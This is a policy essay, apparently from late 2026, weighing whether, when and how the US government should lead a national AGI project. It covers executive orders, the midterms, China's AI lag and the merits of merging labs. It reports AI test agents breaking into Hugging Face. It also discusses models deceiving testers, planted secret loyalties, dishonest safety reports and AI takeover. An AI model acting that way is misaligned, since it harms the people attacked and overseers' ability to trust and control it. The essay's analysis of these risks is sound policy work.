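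The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthopic ultimatum on guardrails* (2026) quotes a different complaint from writers at *Lawfare*, that a defense secretary and a startup's chief executive were settling the military's use of AI by "bilateral haggling" while Congress stayed out of it. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to a government project that starts late. If Congress hasn't said who may direct these companies and on what terms, officials and executives will have to settle it in a hurry, possibly under a deadline.

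The standoff started a wider discussion of nationalization. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, warned that an industry that took white-collar jobs and turned away the military would bring nationalization on itself. The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the Anthropic dispute was "an early dress rehearsal". Futurism reports that his co-host, Casey Newton, didn't think Altman wanted the government to take over, at least for now. Altman's remark shows that a company leader can accept a government project in principle, though he wasn't offering to hand over OpenAI.

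### An order, a stake and a suspension

Trump's June executive order on frontier models was weaker than the one he had planned. He was due to sign a nearly identical order on May 21, but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that its 90-day review period would slow American companies in their race with China. According to *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026), the version he signed on June 2 asks developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, but they can decline.

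Three phone calls may have cut the review period by two-thirds, which supports the view that companies gain influence as AI grows. The government got an earlier look at models whose makers were willing to show them, but no veto. On June 5, Trump signed another directive, on getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. It made the government more eager to buy AI but didn't give it control of the laboratories.

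That same Friday, Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Senior officials had reportedly already discussed buying shares. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, with Anthropic staying out. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, imposing a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Asked about the overlap, Trump said his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart".

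This is the nearest thing to a bipartisan idea about owning AI, but it is mainly about sharing the wealth. If the shares carried votes, a stake as large as Sanders proposed could give the government real influence over the companies' boards, but someone would still have to decide to use that influence to direct research.

Ten days after the June 2 order, the government showed it had more power than the order suggested by barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. US export-control law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the Commerce Department administers most of those rules. The ban seems to apply the same principle, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. That is an inference from the ban's terms, which don't establish which official made the decision or which statute that official relied on.

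If the inference is right, the executive branch can halt the sale of a frontier model without going through Congress or invoking the Defense Production Act, but using that power brought officials no closer to running Anthropic.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack closely resembled one of the events that Aschenbrenner expected to frighten Washington, although its target was less critical than a power grid.

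Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI in response to the incident. The Federal Trade Commission had a broader inquiry into AI companies, but according to Axios it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. OpenAI responded by strengthening its controls and pausing some of its training. Investigations can give officials information they badly need, but nobody with the power to move OpenAI's agents, staff or chips into a government program did so.

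On September 29, the leading companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised, in effect, to police themselves. The accord was voluntary, so the government could not enforce it. It may have made officials more familiar with the companies' internal controls, but it gave them no new legal authority to take over a laboratory.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Hindustan Times, the vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and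 Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

The group's job is to coordinate, though it seems to have the rank to start a project, since it includes the intelligence services, the Pentagon, a regulator and the government's main hiring office. Its reported charter covers risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and water, and whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will also recommend how the government could respond better to such failures, including under its existing powers.

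The group has 120 days to report, so its report is due about February 1, 2027, if the count began with the announcement. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The group could in principle also recommend a government-led project. Four months of study before a decision would leave most of a two-year window but use up two-thirds of a six-month one.

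Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high" because America's adversaries would gain. Someone founding a national project might say the same, but American companies were already ahead, so he could hold this view and still leave the building to them. His models for managing AI risk were the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, which supervise private firms. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative had no lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce any concrete protection.

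In October, following a presidential order, the Marine Corps told its personnel to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Under that guidance, the new term covers the same technology that the law calls AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In November the Pentagon's main AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and the same programs. Officials' use of the term therefore doesn't show that they believe AI far beyond human ability is close.

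The Justice Department also set up a task force, which it announced on November 5. The task force is meant to organize criminal and civil cases involving AI, keep prosecutors from getting in one another's way, and deal with the misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It may help officials use existing laws, but it doesn't give them control over what a laboratory trains.

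Trump's willingness to create offices shows that approval isn't always the obstacle. He started the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, before any of these shocks (BNO News, *Trump signs order creating national “Genesis Mission” for AI research*, 2025). A president can create a small program without a crisis if no powerful company objects.

### What voters said

The November exit polls leave little doubt that voters were worried about AI. Two-thirds told NBC's pollsters that AI would harm society more than it would help, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by NDTV Profit. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56 percent of voters in exit polling called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their vote.

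Neither question measures whether voters want the government to own AI companies or build AI itself. Someone who thinks AI is harmful could want a public laboratory that answers to voters, but could just as easily want fewer laboratories. 43 cities voted to restrict data centers, which is the clearest sign of what people wanted in practice.

Local opposition would be a problem for a government project, as it is for companies. A new secure site would need an enormous building, a lot of electricity and neighbors willing to tolerate both. The government could build on federal land, but it would still have to connect the site to the grid and defend it in Congress. In this respect, growing public alarm makes a project harder to carry out, and perhaps harder to approve.

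### What the elections changed

Anger about data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In Texas and Ohio, two centers of data center construction, Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown used that anger in campaigns to defeat Republican incumbents. Alex Bores, a former New York legislator whom the AI industry had helped defeat in a House primary, told Politico that allying with the worst of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign".

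The midterm election results are evidence against the claim that AI companies can overcome political opposition by spending money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that crypto and AI companies together spent $250 million on the elections, and that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organizations called. Before election day, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described AI groups changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash.

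But the industry's money went to both sides. Public First, a group funded by Amodei and other AI safety advocates, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favor stricter regulation. Ten of the 17 it backed won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state law on AI. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and has support from the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, though many had safe seats. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group after employees objected.

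The party that won the majority in the election controls the congressional committees, which can demand documents and testimony. Congress hadn't been using this power much. Senator Ed Markey said tech executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for all the subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). If those subpoenas cover companies' internal measurements of how much AI speeds up their research, officials could learn months earlier that the window for starting a government-led project has opened.

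New laws will be harder to pass. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. A company that wants to stop a bill needs only one of several people or groups to block it. A national project faces the same obstacles and would also need money every year. A Democratic Congress would have to fund a project run by a Republican president. After campaigning against "AI billionaires", as Representative Greg Casar calls them, Democrats may be willing to investigate Trump's dealings with the companies but less willing to give him a laboratory of his own.

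This is the main way partisanship hurts a project. Both the backlash and the interest in public shares crossed party lines. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (July 2026), by Mike Masnick, mocks Republicans for handing the government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Politicians' positions on ownership can evidently change quickly, but their willingness to give more power to a president of the other party probably changes less.

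### Should the public own the companies?

Some serious advocates of public ownership want it for reasons that have little to do with an intelligence explosion. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors reject them. In an essay on Schneier on Security, they argue that the companies' economics are poor because models cost a great deal to train and lose value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away systems that lag only slightly behind.

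They would split each company in two. The part that invents products would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress, which already manages about $200 billion of research spending. The part that runs the models would become a regulated utility with local or regional owners. Models could then be open and ad-free, and laboratories wouldn't waste electricity on duplicate training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

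Schneier and Sanders's plan would put the government in charge of frontier companies, so it counts as a government-led project. But they call artificial general intelligence a fanciful and antisocial goal, and want public laboratories to make AI useful instead. Their case gets stronger if AI disappoints investors and, by their own reasoning, weaker if AI becomes as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects.

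Ackerman argues that oligarchs shouldn't hold a weapon of mass destruction, which is an argument from danger rather than from a market crash. As evidence of how the companies think, he cites Anthropic's view that regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and he reads this as permission for anything below that number. That reading is harsh, since a threshold for government action doesn't have to permit harm below it. But his wider point, that voters don't choose the threshold if private executives do, is reasonable.

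That argument becomes more persuasive with each frightening incident, so it is the best example of visible stakes increasing support for government ownership. But it doesn't settle what the government should do as owner. A government that owned Anthropic could race ahead, work more slowly or close the laboratory. It could also misuse the models itself. Several readers objected to Schneier and Sanders's essay because they didn't trust the current administration to run an AI company for the public good.

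Thierer uses history to argue against state ownership of AI. Writing for R Street Institute, he says every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for political control or even state ownership, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth, and that AI is only the latest example. If he's right, growing demand for public control is mainly a sign that a technology has become important, not that the government would manage it well.

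That is a useful warning against treating alarm as an argument. But people also demanded government control of nuclear weapons, and almost nobody now thinks private companies should own them. Thierer needs to show that AI is more like the technologies the United States left in private hands. Buntz reports a more specific objection from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, who argues that foreign customers wouldn't trust a company partly owned by the US government, just as Americans don't trust Huawei. The government could therefore damage a company's business by buying into it, even if it never interfered.

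A government could also own assets other than the company. Kim's newspaper column *Why we need a TVA for AI* uses the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, as a model. During the First World War, the US government began building a dam and explosives plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. Henry Ford offered in 1921 to buy the plants and lease the dam, but Congress turned him down, and the site later became part of the public power system. Advocates of a similar approach to AI want more public control of compute, electricity and data, and some want "golden shares" that would let a government veto dangerous decisions. Muscle Shoals suggests that a government can keep an asset it built in an emergency and find a larger use for it later, which is one reason to start small and early, although in that case the process took more than a decade.

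### The companies ask for limits

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes public statements that the heads of the leading laboratories all made within hours of one another on November 30. Amodei asked Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with each company proving its safeguards before going further. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI.

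Amodei also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. This would directly slow the loop in which AI improves AI. If a company finished a model every four months and immediately used it to develop the next, a 90-day pause would stretch each round to about seven months. A pause that bound every company would give a government more time to set up a project if it later wanted one.

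Axios had also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, writing that Anthropic had delayed work on its next model by six weeks. So the most advanced systems were staying inside the laboratories, as people who doubted that support would grow had predicted, but outsiders still heard about them from staff and eventually from Amodei.

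Sacks objected that Amodei's rules amounted to "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford them and small ones couldn't. He has a point about the cost of audits, but a start-up with a small custom model might not have to pay for them, since a law could apply only to the largest developers. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first public appeal in September, there were no new laws.

If Congress enacted the limits the companies asked for, the government would gain more power over frontier AI than it gained from anything else in 2026. It could stop a training run, and it would need officials in the laboratories who understood the work there. But the companies would still choose and fund the research, which may be one reason their leaders can ask for the limits so openly.

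Aschenbrenner's forecast hasn't failed yet. He allowed until 2028 and expected the change to come slowly and then all at once, in which case the months before it would look much like the end of 2026. Washington did become far more concerned, roughly on his schedule. But AI had begun to speed up research at Anthropic with no government project in place, which already casts doubt on his expectation that the project would come first.

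The alarms of 2026 also came mostly from American companies' systems. People who fear those systems tend to want the companies to slow down, allow outside scrutiny or give up some of their profits. The United States built the atomic bomb and landed on the moon to compete with foreign rivals, and fear of a rival gives a government a reason to build. If China appeared to be catching up, Clayton's worry about not being first might lead him to a quite different conclusion.

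## How does the lead over rivals change the best time to start?

In late 2026, most estimates put China's best public AI models three to nine months behind America's. That lead affects when a government should start a project, because merging the American laboratories would use up some of it. A project that merged them early might have time to regain the lost months. One that merged them just before the most dangerous stage could lose most of its lead to reorganization, when it would have much better uses for the time.

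### What a lead is for

A project's lead is the time its closest rival would need to reach the project's present level, so it is roughly how long the project can stop before the rival catches up. Suppose its staff discover that their newest model deceives its testers. They could spend five months finding out why and still be ahead if their lead were six months. If it were three weeks, they would have to choose between building on a model they don't trust and letting a rival overtake them.

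In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that the crucial time to slow down is between human-level AI and superintelligence, because that is when AI first threatens humanity's existence and when work on safety and governance is particularly valuable. A country with a big lead can slow down and still stay ahead, so they point out that speeding up American development now could reduce racing later. This works best if governments judge the gap correctly. If officials in Washington believe China is one month behind when it is really eight, they will rush unnecessarily.

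No single company can use the whole American lead over China to slow down today. Suppose Anthropic were eight months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only one month ahead of OpenAI. If Anthropic paused for two months on its own, OpenAI would pass it. A government could avoid this by merging the companies or by making them all pause at once. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill wants a coalition of democracies to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI development, partly so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion. He thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

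### Why four months can hide a much larger gap

Analysts often measure China's lag behind the United States in AI by counting the months since the release of the American model that matches today's best Chinese one. That lag can stay the same while the gap in capability grows several times larger.

Suppose an American project is four months ahead of a Chinese one and both advance at the same pace. The American project then automates its research and moves five times as fast for three months, while the Chinese project continues at the old pace. The Americans make 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese make three, so the gap grows from four months' worth of progress to 16. But the Chinese project has now reached a level that the Americans passed four months ago, so the lag in calendar time is still four months.

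How long the Americans can safely pause depends on how soon the Chinese project automates its own research. At the old pace, the project would need 16 months to reach the Americans' present level. If it automated its research equally well the next day, it would need a little over three months. A government planning a pause therefore has to estimate when its rival will automate research, and comparing released models doesn't help much.

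A lead of a few months could matter far more once AI speeds up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a century of technological progress might take only a decade, in which case a four-month lead would contain more than three years of progress at the old pace. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that progress could run into obstacles and competitors could soon catch up, or that a large enough intelligence explosion might make the first project to build AGI a de facto world government. A lead that big would give the project plenty of time to be careful, but it would also give the people in charge a great deal of power over everyone else.

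### How far behind is China?

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives estimates of China's lag from Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI, along with a higher one of its own. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate appears in The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of these estimates cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

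| Date | Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, on overall ability | About 8 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| October 5, 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Top Chinese and US models, on the LiveBench test | 3 percent |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM 5.3, from China's Zhipu, and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
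| Late 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months |

Bloomberg's figure is a percentage gap on a test, which can't be converted into months of lead. The gap looks small, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May, according to Bloomberg's analyst Robert Lea. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, but when two models both answer most of the questions correctly, the last few points may represent a lot of work. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and Lea cautioned that such rankings shift.

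Other tests show larger gaps between models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Tom's Hardware found Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, or 28 percent lower. Part of that gap comes from the choice of tests, because Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests Artificial Analysis had recently added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

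The estimates also compare different models at different times, and a single American or Chinese release can change the gap overnight. Mozilla's estimate covers open-weight models in general, many but not all of which are Chinese. None of the estimates include unreleased models, so the true American lead may be longer than these figures suggest.

Analysts disagree about whether China is closing the gap with the United States. Lea credits China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers who get the most out of domestic chips, and he doubts that American export controls are useful. Tom's Hardware describes a widening gap, with Washington tightening the rules on Chinese companies renting chips in other Asian countries and Zhipu reportedly delaying its releases as a result. American companies have also made their models harder to copy through distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories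 deny that their progress depends on distillation. If it does, a government project that stopped releasing its models would slow its rivals, and its lead would last longer than a comparison of public models implies.

Six months seems a reasonable working estimate of the lag between public models, but nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of the lag between private models.

### Would merging the laboratories widen the lead?

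Davidson and Hadshar use "centralizing" to mean merging all Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They use "Western" to mean mostly American, because they assume that AGI will arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it first, and because most of Google DeepMind's data centers are in the United States.

A merger would help the lead mainly by pooling the companies' chips, so that a single project could run larger experiments and train larger models than any of them could alone. One commenter on an online forum suggested that the merged project might also have more money, since it could charge monopoly prices and pay researchers less once they had nowhere else to work.

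However, Davidson and Hadshar expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less innovative. They also worry that China would try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, or merge its own laboratories in response. If China merged them faster and more efficiently, the American lead could shrink. They conclude that the overall effect on the lead is unclear.

Even a longer lead might not make a government more cautious. A government that merged its laboratories to beat China would have told voters, staff and Congress that speed was essential. Davidson and Hadshar point out that its leaders might then find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even though the longer lead would give them more time to do so.

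### An illustrative calculation

Timing matters because a merger delays research at first and makes up the lost time gradually. As an illustration, suppose the United States leads China by 4 months, reorganizing the laboratories sets research back by 3 months, and pooled compute speeds it up by 30 percent. For simplicity, the faster pace is counted from the day the project starts. Each month of work then adds 0.3 months to the lead.

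If the government starts 12 months before the critical stage, the project gains 3.6 months from pooled compute and has a lead of 4 + 3.6 − 3 = 4.6 months when it gets there. If it starts 2 months before, it gains only 0.6 months and its lead is 1.6 months. The merger has to run for 10 months before the gain from pooled compute makes up for the 3 months lost by merging.

The result changes if China pools its compute too. Suppose China does so on the same day and gains the same 30 percent.

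| Start before the critical stage | China doesn't respond | China merges without losing time | China merges and also loses 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8.2 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 12 months | 4.6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 2 months | 1.6 months | 1 month | 4 months |

If China merges its laboratories smoothly, it cancels the whole American gain, and the United States has given up three months with no benefit. If China's merger is equally disruptive, both countries end up where they began. The American lead does not grow in either case, however early the government starts.

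China would probably take some time to respond. If it took six months and then merged smoothly, the early project would be left with a 2.8-month lead. If a project started two months before the critical stage, China couldn't respond in time, but the lead would still be only 1.6 months.

An early start is better in this example only because the merged project is faster than the separate companies. If bureaucracy made it 10 percent slower instead, a project that started 12 months early would reach the critical stage slightly behind China, while one that started 2 months early would still be 0.8 months ahead. So someone who expects a government project to be slow should want it to start late, or not at all.

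The government could also contract with the existing companies instead of carrying out a merger. If the contracts used up half a month of the lead and did not speed up the work, they would leave a lead of 3.5 months whether the government signed them early or late. This is better than the late merger and worse than a successful early one. The risk of wasting the lead by reorganizing late applies mainly to projects that move people and equipment.

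If the merger would really take 10 months to produce a net benefit, the government might have very little time to decide. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If the critical stage came at the end of that year, the merger would have to begin by about the end of February, a few weeks after the Super Intelligence Force is due to report.

### How would China respond?

China would probably notice an American merger quickly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends treating China as a competent actor with advanced spying abilities. It also says American security is unlikely to stop China from following technical developments inside American projects.

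Readers of the forum version disagreed about what China would do with that knowledge. One argued that Davidson and Hadshar should compare projects at the same level of capability. In this reader's view, a powerful model is equally worth stealing whether a merged project or one of several companies built it, and a merged project would guard it better. Davidson and Hadshar replied that the merger itself would change China's behavior. If the US government put all its resources into one AGI project, Chinese leaders might conclude that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States meant to dominate. They would then try harder to build AGI and to steal it.

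The reader answered that this assumes the Americans would merge to beat China, when they might do so to make AI safe. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that the motive would matter but thought competition with China was a much more likely one. They had good reason to think so in 2024. The alarms of 2026 make a merger for safety somewhat easier to imagine, although Chinese officials would still have to believe that safety was the motive.

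Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that China might lack the compute to respond fully, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead. This has become more plausible since they wrote, because the rules on rented chips are now tighter. But controls that limit what China can build now also encourage it to develop its own chips, so an early project would depend on a shortage that might end before the critical stage.

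A longer lead could also provoke conflict. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on whether a faster race makes conflict between states more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology, even if they are wrong. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack first. The American project would then want a lead long enough to allow a pause but not so long, or so hard to gauge, that China feels it has to act, though nobody knows how to aim for such a lead.

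### The case against a single project

Davidson and Hadshar say it is very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad, and they warn against being very confident that it would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad overall, because it would concentrate too much power.

When several companies compete, each has the knowledge and motive to expose another's misconduct, and each has to sell good products to survive. A single project would face neither pressure, so it could keep its best systems for itself and leave everyone else with weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The authors think these conditions would make a coup easier. A small group inside the project might give its AI systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases toward that group's interests, and few outsiders would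 have the expertise to discover them.

A government could write rules against these dangers. It could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, require the project to publish its risk analyses, and ban it from political lobbying or investing in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. The government could repeal them, and a project with superhuman AI might ignore them, whereas a company that competes for customers has to keep serving them.

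They also think merging has smaller benefits than it seems to. Regulation could reduce reckless competition among American companies. Competition can also improve safety, since it gives companies reasons to criticize one another's systems and publish safety research. The government could provide strong security to several companies, not just one. And if China speeds up in response, the merger does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover or to help the United States reach AGI first.

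Much of this depends on how one ranks the dangers. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong goals at under 10 percent, and they note that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who puts it at 50 percent might accept a serious risk of dictatorship to gain more time to make AI safe. Davidson and Hadshar say they could be wrong for this reason, or because only a single project could be properly secured, or because good regulation is too difficult.

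They reject the argument that centralization is inevitable. Rising costs might reduce the number of companies without reducing it to one, and a government that wants to be involved can hire companies instead of merging them. But they accept that if a merger is going to happen anyway, people should start working toward a good version soon, so even opponents of centralization have a reason to care about its design early.

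### Fewer projects, fewer gambles?

In the most developed reply on the forum, a reader compares AGI projects to drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are AI systems that do what people want, others are systems that don't, and one bad draw could be catastrophic. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent with two projects and about 26 percent with six. The reader also thinks attackers generally have the advantage over defenders, so a safe AI that arrives three months before a dangerous one wouldn't provide much protection.

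The chances of failure aren't really independent. If every company trains its models in similar ways, one company's failure makes the others more likely to fail, so extra projects add less risk than calculated. Davidson objected that one good project might also keep the others from failing. It could find a reliable way to make AI safe and share it, or produce strong experimental evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. He thought this would be less likely if the government picked one of the five leading laboratories at random and closed the others. The reader doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with competitors.

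Davidson thought that several projects were much better than one at the time and would remain so for the next few years. He expected that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman, when a single bad system might be able to design weapons that could end civilization. This is an argument for merging late, so that several companies try different approaches while mistakes are survivable and the government reduces their number as the systems become more dangerous. But in the calculation above, a late merger leaves very little lead, so there would be fewer dangerous systems but less time to study each one. In a later exchange, one of the two authors wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

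Other readers thought a single project would be slower. One blamed centralization for decades of slow progress in nuclear fusion, arguing that supporters of very large reactors won most of the public money and that better designs never got a chance. Another replied that the necessary magnets and electronics didn't exist in the 1960s. A third pointed out that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and code, so the best of several companies would probably be better run than a single project. People who want more time for safety research might welcome a slower project, but it would give them that time only if China slowed down too.

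A merged project would have a clear advantage at the critical stage because fewer people would have to agree to a pause, and staff who saw a warning sign could investigate it without worrying about a domestic competitor. Davidson and Hadshar accept that stopping one project could be a lot easier than stopping several, though strict supervision of all the companies might achieve much the same.

The forum discussion also includes a proposed compromise. A central project would do only the initial large-scale training and the accompanying safety tests, while more than five companies would adapt and sell the resulting models. The government could then pool most of the compute and control the pace without running the whole industry. However, the companies could still race during later training if a large share of a model's ability came from that stage.

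### When a month of delay is worth most

MacAskill gives a further reason to save the lead for later in his Forethought notes on an international AGI project. He expects far more work to go into safety once AI systems can do the research, so a month of delay after that point would allow much more safety work than a month before it.

Suppose 500 people work on AI safety today and automated researchers will later do the work of another 50,000 (both numbers are invented). A month's pause would then give the field 50,500 person-months of work, about a hundred times the 500 it would give today. The benefit would probably be smaller, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same chips. But even if useful results grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, the later month would produce about ten times as much as a month today.

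If safety research works best just before dangerous AI arrives, the best plan may be to get as close as possible and then stop. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this argument among the reasons people give for not slowing down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. Under many assumptions, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he favors pausing at that point because safety research should advance fastest soon after AGI exists, when researchers have the real system to study.

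Bostrom prefers speed partly because he judges the timing by what is good for people alive now, who will die of old age or disease if no technology saves them. Someone who gives more weight to future generations would accept a longer delay. The best length for a pause also depends on how fast safety research moves. A short pause is enough if it moves very fast, and waiting gains little if it barely moves. In the model, longer pauses work best when the pace is between these extremes. According to Mindplex, the best delays are often months or single-digit years, so the longer ones would outlast the American lead, and the United States could take them only if China paused as well.

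The argument also assumes that AI systems will be useful safety researchers while people still have reason to distrust them. MacAskill thinks that systems at around the human level could be controlled, or simply paid, even if their goals were somewhat wrong. But a system that can do research may also be able to write safety reports that are persuasive but mistaken or dishonest, so people would have to check them. If 50,000 automated researchers share 500 human reviewers, the safety progress made in a month will depend on how much work the reviewers can check.

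Some kinds of preparation also cannot wait for automated researchers, because AI can do little to speed up legislation or construction. A government that plans to get close to dangerous AI and then stop has to recognize when it is close. That can be hard to see until months afterward, as the outside evidence on Anthropic's progress showed.

Still, MacAskill's argument gives a government a sensible way to use its lead, which is to save it for later. Before AI can do research, the government should avoid pauses that use up months for little benefit, unless it needs them to prepare. It should also do any disruptive reorganization then, while losing a month matters less. In the illustrative calculation, the project that starts two months before the critical stage loses 2.4 of its 4 months of lead. If each of those months would have been as useful as ten earlier ones, the project has lost its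 most valuable time to tasks like merging payrolls and computer systems.

MacAskill would also have the project build a bigger lead first. He wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, ideally starting fairly soon. On current trends, he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Governments might find it very hard to put that much into one project, let alone $10 trillion, so the chance to get decisively ahead by outspending everyone won't last. He accepts that larger runs would bring AGI sooner and would "gladly trade" that for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start.

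That trade is risky because the larger training runs would come first and the pauses later. If the government lost its lead, lost an election or became unwilling to pause in between, it would have brought the danger closer for no benefit. The plan also works badly if larger runs matter less than better algorithms, because a rival with fewer chips could catch up by finding or stealing the right idea.

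A smaller proposal would use some of the lead without first trying to enlarge it. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests that the United States commit in advance to pausing for one month once a panel of experts confirms that AI has crossed a defined threshold. During that month, it would call an international convention to decide what to do next. If it had a six-month lead, it would still have five months left even if nobody else joined the pause, and the government wouldn't have to own or merge any laboratories.

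## What are the dangers of a secret project started late?

A government that reaches the last months before superintelligence with a small lead will be tempted to hide what it is doing. If it hides the project, a few dozen people may have to judge whether the most powerful AI in the world is safe, and they may gain enormous power if they are right. A rival state may also discover the project when it has almost no time to think. Secrecy has benefits, but a government can get most of them by hiding how its AI works, without hiding that the project exists.

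### Why late projects tend to be secret

One reason a late project would be secret is that laws take too long to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, nearly three years after ChatGPT launched, while Amodei thought in early 2026 that powerful AI might be one or two years away. Officials who can't wait for a law will use the powers they already have, through contracts and private requests, which don't require public debate.

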